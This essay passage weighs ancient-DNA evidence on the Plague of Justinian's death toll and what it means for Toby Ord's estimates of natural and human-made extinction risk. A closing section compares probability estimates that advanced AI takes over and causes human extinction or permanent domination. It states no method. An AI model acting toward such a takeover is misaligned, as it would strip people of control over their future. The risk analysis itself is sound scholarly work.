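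Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification*, greatly extended the search by testing sites in Germany, Austria, France, Spain and Britain. For the Bavarian part of the study, they chose shared graves because mass graves are rare in the cemeteries of small settlements. This is a sensible way to find the bacterium, but the proportion of positive results cannot give a death rate, because the sample favours people who probably died in an epidemic and leaves out most of those buried alone.

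Sarris gives particular weight to Edix Hill, an Anglo-Saxon cemetery in Cambridgeshire. Several people buried there had plague, and their strain belongs to the earliest known branch of the first plague pandemic. Sarris suggests that the disease may have reached England before it reached the Mediterranean, perhaps through Scandinavia. Singer (2024), in *Contextualising Edix Hill*, uses British archaeology and texts to argue that plague reached Britain at least twice.

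Edix Hill shows that plague could reach a remote village, which matters to the death toll because most people in the sixth century lived in villages. The maximalist case requires the disease to have spread that widely, but wide spread alone does not prove it. Hendrik Poinar, the geneticist on the PNAS team, said in Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn’t that bad, say researchers* (2019) that the presence of the pathogen "does not in itself mean catastrophe".

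### The mass grave at Jerash

In 2019, Mordechai and Eisenberg could still object that nobody had found plague DNA in the eastern Mediterranean, where the disease supposedly did the most damage. Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues removed that objection in *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (2025), which reported plague DNA from a mass grave at Jerash in Jordan, about 330 km from Pelusium. Archaeologists had uncovered the grave in 1993. It held the remains of about 150 adults and 80 children in two chambers beneath the seats of the city's disused chariot racetrack (hippodrome).

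Adapa and colleagues had access to only a small part of the remains, from which they chose 37 well-preserved molars and two ribs. They recovered plague genomes from eight teeth belonging to five people. The Jerash genomes differed from one another by at most about one DNA letter per million, but from some related strains by more than 30 per million. This similarity suggests that the five people died in the same outbreak.

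The team's third paper on the first plague pandemic appeared in the *Journal of Archaeological Science* in January 2026. According to the University of South Florida, where several of the researchers work, it aimed to look beyond the pathogen to the victims and how they had lived. Rays Jiang, who led the research, told Michigan Public (2026) that the grave "was filled within days" and contained no grave goods. Nautilus' *A Closer Look at an Elusive Ancient Plague* gives the time as days or weeks. Either would mean that people were dying too fast for normal burial.

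The 2025 and 2026 papers both link the grave to the Plague of Justinian in the wider sense, which covers the whole period to 750. The bodies lay above a layer of discarded pottery from the second half of the sixth century, so the burials must date from after about 550, when the outbreak of 541–544 was over. Adapa and colleagues date the grave to roughly 550–660, while Michigan Public places the outbreak that killed these people in the mid-seventh century.

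The later date does not fit easily with Michigan Public's account of potters fleeing the hippodrome and leaving unfired pots behind. If the potters fled this outbreak, the pots and the bodies should be about the same age, but the pots date from before 600. On either date, the Jerash outbreak belongs to a later wave of the first plague pandemic, so its dead are not part of any toll for 541–544.

Jerash shows that plague could overwhelm an eastern city, even one that no surviving account of the plague mentions. This weakens the revisionist argument from silence, since a chronicler's failure to mention an outbreak does not mean that none occurred. But the grave doesn't give a death rate even for Jerash. If the city had 10,000 people, 230 deaths would be 2.3% of the population, but nobody knows how many more victims lie elsewhere. Extending the result to the empire would be riskier still, because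 archaeologists notice mass graves but have no similar way of noticing towns that escaped the plague.

### Common ground and the evidence still missing

Plague specialists are now less concerned with the total death toll. Green (2026), a historian of disease, writes in *Pasts Imperfect (11.19.26)* that the field has found ways to study the pandemic's impact without treating "numbers alone" as meaningful. The biggest debates are about when the bacterium moved and in which direction, questions that genomes can help to answer. She also urges historians to check where scientific evidence ends and argument begins. Her description suggests that specialists are not close to agreeing on a death toll.

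Both sides accept that *Yersinia pestis* caused the epidemic, that it killed people across a vast area and hit Constantinople hard, and that the Eastern Roman state survived. In *Contextualising Catastrophe*, Eisenberg and Mordechai also agree that the empire's population fell over late antiquity, but they do not accept that plague explains the decline.

Mordechai and Eisenberg wrote in 2019 that a few more positive DNA tests would not change their minds, because researchers must weigh them against all the burials without plague. They would find it much harder to explain securely dated mass graves from the 540s in many towns and villages, or tax registers from several provinces that listed large numbers of vacant farms immediately after the outbreak. Maximalists would find it equally hard to explain registers that showed the same families still on the same farms, or a large DNA survey of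 ordinary single graves from the 540s that found hardly any plague, provided that other DNA in the teeth had survived well.

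## Humanity's survival record and the comparison with human-made risks

Ord's main argument about natural extinction risk depends on one historical fact, that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Even a complete set of sixth-century tax registers would not affect the argument.

If natural hazards have the same chance, p, of wiping out humanity in every century, then the chance of surviving one century is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries in a row is (1 − p)^2000.

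| Extinction risk per century (p) | Chance of lasting 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 82% |
| 0.001% | 98% |

If the natural extinction risk were 1% per century, humanity's survival so far would be almost unbelievably lucky. At 0.1%, it would be mildly lucky. Below 0.01%, survival is so likely that the record gives little basis for distinguishing one level of risk from another. The odds of survival alone also don't give the probability that the risk is at a particular level, which depends on how plausible each level seemed beforehand.

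Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a yearly version of the same calculation. If μ is the extinction rate per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They find the rates at which this chance drops to 1 in 10 and to 1 in a million. They are modestly confident that the true rate is below the first and nearly certain that it is below the second.

| Survival record | Limit with modest confidence | Limit with near certainty |
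|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.1% a century | 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 a year, or 0.07% a century | 1 in 23,000 a year, or 0.4% a century |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 a year, or 0.01% a century | 1 in 140,000 a year, or 0.07% a century |

Ord's limit of 0.1% per century matches the modest limit in the first row. He calls any higher risk "incompatible" with the evidence, which is too strong for the 200,000-year record alone, since a species facing a 0.1% risk per century would have about a one-in-seven chance of surviving that long. The two-million-year record of the genus supports his claim better, but other human species died out during that time, so it is less clear that the whole period counts as survival.

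This calculation doesn't use death tolls. If the Plague of Justinian had killed half the people on Earth, or had never happened, t and every limit in the table would be the same.

### The objection that only survivors can look back

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned that arguments from long survival can give "a false sense of security". Nobody is left to study the record of a destroyed world, so every observer finds a record of survival, however dangerous the universe is.

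*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the bias with a simple model. In a version with invented numbers, half of 100 Earth-like planets suffer a great catastrophe, and humans evolve on all of the untouched planets but only a tenth of the damaged ones. Humans then live on 50 untouched planets and five damaged ones, so only 9% of these populations would find a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50%.

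Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer by adding a second process to their model. After humans appear, they must develop the ability to study their own history, which might happen early or late. If extinction were very likely, nearly all the slow developers would die out first, so those who succeeded would have done so unusually fast. Suppose that humans typically die out after 1,000 years and that science takes a million years on average. The few who developed science would typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their record of survival would be short. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be evidence of low risk. In the simplest version of the model, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to arise.

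This answer fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Every observer would then have a long survival record behind them, so the record would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is only suggestive, since developing art is very different from developing the science needed to date fossils.

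Their comparisons with other species are more persuasive, because scientists could exist today whether or not those species had lasted. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% per century. Corrected for gaps in the fossil record, the typical lifespan of human-like species was about 970,000 years, which suggests a risk of roughly 0.01% per century. These figures are well below the limits from the 200,000-year record and close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for total natural risk.

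### How often great pandemics strike

The plague's death toll does affect a count of great pandemics. Ord lists four since 541, or about 0.27 per century. If the revisionists are right and the Plague of Justinian was too small to belong on the list, the rate falls to about 0.20.

But 0.27 is too high even if the maximalists are right, because the period starts at an outbreak and that outbreak is included in the count. Counting only the three pandemics that followed in the next 14.8 centuries again gives 0.20. Moving the start back to the year 1 would also fix the problem, as long as any earlier pandemics of similar size were counted.

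With so few events, the difference between 0.27 and 0.20 hardly matters. If pandemics occur at random, four in this period are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.7 per century. The threshold for how deadly a pandemic must be to count matters more. *Estimated future mortality pathogens epidemic and pandemic potential* (2023), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, puts the chance of an event as deadly as Covid-19 at 2–3% a year. That would mean two or three per century, about ten times the rate for Ord's great pandemics.

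### Recovery and the lack of a precedent

If the Plague of Justinian was milder than thought, humanity has suffered one fewer great disaster, but we also have less evidence that civilisation can recover from one.

By a rough calculation, these two effects nearly cancel. If each great pandemic had a 44% chance of ending civilisation for good, civilisation would still survive four of them one time in ten. With only three pandemics, a 54% chance each time gives the same odds of survival. Multiplying these chances by the frequencies above gives an upper limit on the risk of about 12% per century with the plague and 11% without it. Both limits are roughly a thousand times Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, so his list of past pandemics cannot support an estimate that low, with or without the plague.

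The longer record of civilisation sets only a weak limit on the risk of permanent collapse. Farming societies have existed for about 100 centuries, so at the 1-in-10 standard, the survival formula excludes only risks above about 2.3% per century.

Muehlhauser is also cautious because, by his estimates, no catastrophe in recorded history killed more than 10% of humanity within three decades, and none since the Industrial Revolution killed more than 5%. The worst were the Black Death, at about 9.7%, and the conquests of Genghis Khan, at about 9.5%. He quotes the researcher Nick Beckstead, who compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone who knows little about trees. That person could not be confident that the sapling would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

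Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about lasting damage at a loss of about 15% of the world's population. He calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary and got it by multiplying the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza, about 4.1%, by four and rounding down.

Removing the Plague of Justinian would not change the upper end of Ord's record of catastrophes humanity has survived, because the Black Death was worse. Only an extreme maximalist estimate of the Justinianic death toll would change it. If that plague killed half of everyone in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, it killed 11–13% of humanity, which would be a precedent above 10%. Ord can also reply that single regions have recovered from far greater losses, although they had undamaged regions nearby.

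### From 3% to everyone

We can infer little from either 3% or 10% about the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate that chance by extrapolating from the historical pattern. It assumes that deaths follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in severity makes an event rarer by the same factor. It fits this curve to the worst years for epidemics since 1500 and reads off the chance of a year in which everyone dies.

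The estimated annual chance of extinction depends almost entirely on which years go into the fit. Using all years in which epidemics killed at least 1.3% of humanity, it is 0.08%. Using only years above 7.3%, it is about one in a million. Using only the two worst years, the probability has 33 zeros after the decimal point.

The data are also poor. To correct for missing records, the writer multiplies the known deaths of 1520 by about sixteen. With similar corrections, the estimated death toll from epidemics between 1545 and 1548 is 29% of the world's population, mostly in the Americas. That is nearly three times Ord's upper limit for all the deaths from disease that followed European contact.

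The Plague of Justinian is too early for this dataset, and including it would barely change the results, because Ord's 3% death toll, spread over three years, is about 1% a year. That is below the cut-off for the fit that gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.08%. Humanity's survival record is much more informative. A yearly risk of 0.08% is about twelve times the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow, so it could be right only if modern conditions have made disease far more dangerous.

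*Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves. James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, assumes that 7,000 people would be enough to restart the population. On that assumption, a disease would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of people alive today. The plague of 541 does not show how a disease could kill the last few thousand people, whether it killed 1% of humanity or 13%.

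### Whether the past is still a guide

David Manheim argued in 2018 that the chance of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. Earlier analysts had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because the record contains almost none. Manheim objected that records left by survivors are biased and that the causes of pandemics have changed, so the past rate may no longer apply.

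Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use their model to answer much of the first objection, at least for extinction, but they accept the second. Their limits cover only risks that have stayed level or fallen, and, citing Manheim, they warn that modern travel could carry a once-local disease much further. They calculate that for natural disease to pose a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year, human activity must have raised the risk by a factor of at least 14, or 870 under their tightest limit.

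The evidence is mixed on whether pandemic risk is rising or falling. In Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, the environmental health scientist William Pan suggests that outbreaks are becoming more frequent because of population growth, environmental damage and closer contact with animals that carry disease. Yet *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* finds that the share of humanity killed by epidemics has fallen by about 1% a year since 1500, though part of that fall comes from the large upward corrections to early death tolls. Outbreaks could be more frequent and still kill a smaller share of people if medicine has improved faster than conditions for spread have worsened. But neither trend is good evidence about the risk from a rare disease that modern medicine might fail to control.

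Manheim's objection therefore gives good reason to doubt a confident estimate for natural pandemics, but little reason to doubt the low estimates for asteroids or exploding stars, because human activity has not made those more common.

### Estimating human-made risk separately

Comparing natural risk with human-made risk requires a separate estimate of human-made risk, because a low natural risk does not make human-made risk high. The survival record is too short to provide that estimate. Applying the survival formula to the eighty years since the first nuclear weapons would exclude only extinction risks above about 94% per century, which leaves open both very high risk and almost none. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have even shorter histories, so the formula would exclude even less for them.

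Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but concede that this judgement "relies far more on speculation". Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. But the one in a thousand figure is an assumption. At one in ten thousand, the risk would fall below that limit, though it might still exceed the true natural risk, which could be far lower.

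Researchers can at least begin to estimate the risk from engineered pandemics by looking at laboratory accidents. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie start with a report's estimate of a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance that an accident in risky American research causes a pandemic. They double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016–0.8%. The report's worst case was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Researchers must also estimate the chance that a pandemic would cause extinction, and they have no past cases to base that on.

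Thorstad thinks Ord never supplies that step. Ord describes a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists and more than 20 tons of smallpox and plague. In reply, Thorstad cites a specialist's judgement that the programme never produced a weapon capable of changing the outcome of a battle. Ord also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and failed to weaponise anthrax. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that a motive would not show that anyone will have the means.

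A reader answered that biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than biology today, and that nobody can have data about it yet. This is a good reason not to treat past failures as a limit on future risk. But it does not justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over one of 1 in 300, and Thorstad is right that Ord gives readers no way to check it.

Fodor tries to make each step explicit. He estimates a 1% chance that a pathogen capable of extinction is possible at all, 10% that it becomes feasible this century, 20% that someone makes and releases it, 10% that public health measures fail everywhere, and 10% that medicine fails too. Multiplying these gives a risk of 2 in a million. His method is easier to criticise than Ord's, which is an advantage, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. A pathogen that spreads despite quarantine may well resist medicine too, and raising the last two estimates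 to 50% for that reason makes the total 25 times higher. Fodor warns against taking his numbers very seriously.

Forecasters disagree almost as widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record of past predictions) gave a 1-in-10,000 chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The median domain expert gave about 1 in 100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) separates this disagreement into two parts. The experts thought an engineered pandemic about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. The two groups disagreed more about whether such a pandemic would end in extinction, which has no historical precedent. The experts' forecasts imply a 3.9% chance and the superforecasters' imply 0.2%, a difference of about twenty times.

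An older survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, described in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, gave a median of 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100. Comparing each estimate with Ord's 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics shows how much the conclusion depends on the human-made side:

| Source | Risk from engineered pandemics | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
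| Ord | 1 in 30 | about 330 times as high |
| 2008 survey | 1 in 50 | 200 times |
| Tournament experts | about 1 in 100 | about 100 times |
| Tournament superforecasters | 1 in 10,000 | equal |
| Fodor | 1 in 500,000 | one-fiftieth |

The comparison is approximate, because Ord includes permanent collapse while the others estimate extinction, and the periods differ slightly.

### The step to AI

The estimates for AI have the same structure. Like Ord, Fodor starts from a 50% chance that AI surpasses humans this century. He then gives a 10% chance to each of three further steps: that the AI is able to take over, that it has a reason to, and that the result is extinction or permanent domination. Multiplying these probabilities gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, compared with Ord's 1 in 10.

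AI has advanced so quickly since then that 50% now looks low for the first step, but raising it would increase both totals by the same proportion. Ord and Fodor disagree about what happens afterwards. Ord gives a 20% chance that humanity loses control, which is two hundred times Fodor's 0.1%. Evidence about ancient plagues or the age of *Homo sapiens* doesn't help to decide between these estimates. Fodor may be multiplying the probabilities of closely related steps, since a system able to take over might also be able to keep control. Ord gives only a single figure, so readers have to guess at the steps within it.

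Ord reconsidered his estimates in February 2024 without publishing new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines were ready within a year, faster than the minimum of two years experts had expected. He also worried that language models would help more people create dangerous pathogens. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that people still disagree about that danger because there has been no real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

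Ord was somewhat reassured about AI because language models were not inherently agents pursuing goals and had absorbed a great deal about human values from their training text. But the race between the largest technology companies worried him. Developers now routinely turn language models into agents, which weakens the first reason for reassurance.

Others suspect that the leading estimates are far too high. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, a June 2026 essay that links to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, applies the "optimizer's curse", the tendency for the largest of many uncertain estimates to be an overestimate. If Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics were 50,000 times too high, the corrected figure would be 1 in 1.5 million, less than a hundredth of his figure for natural pandemics.
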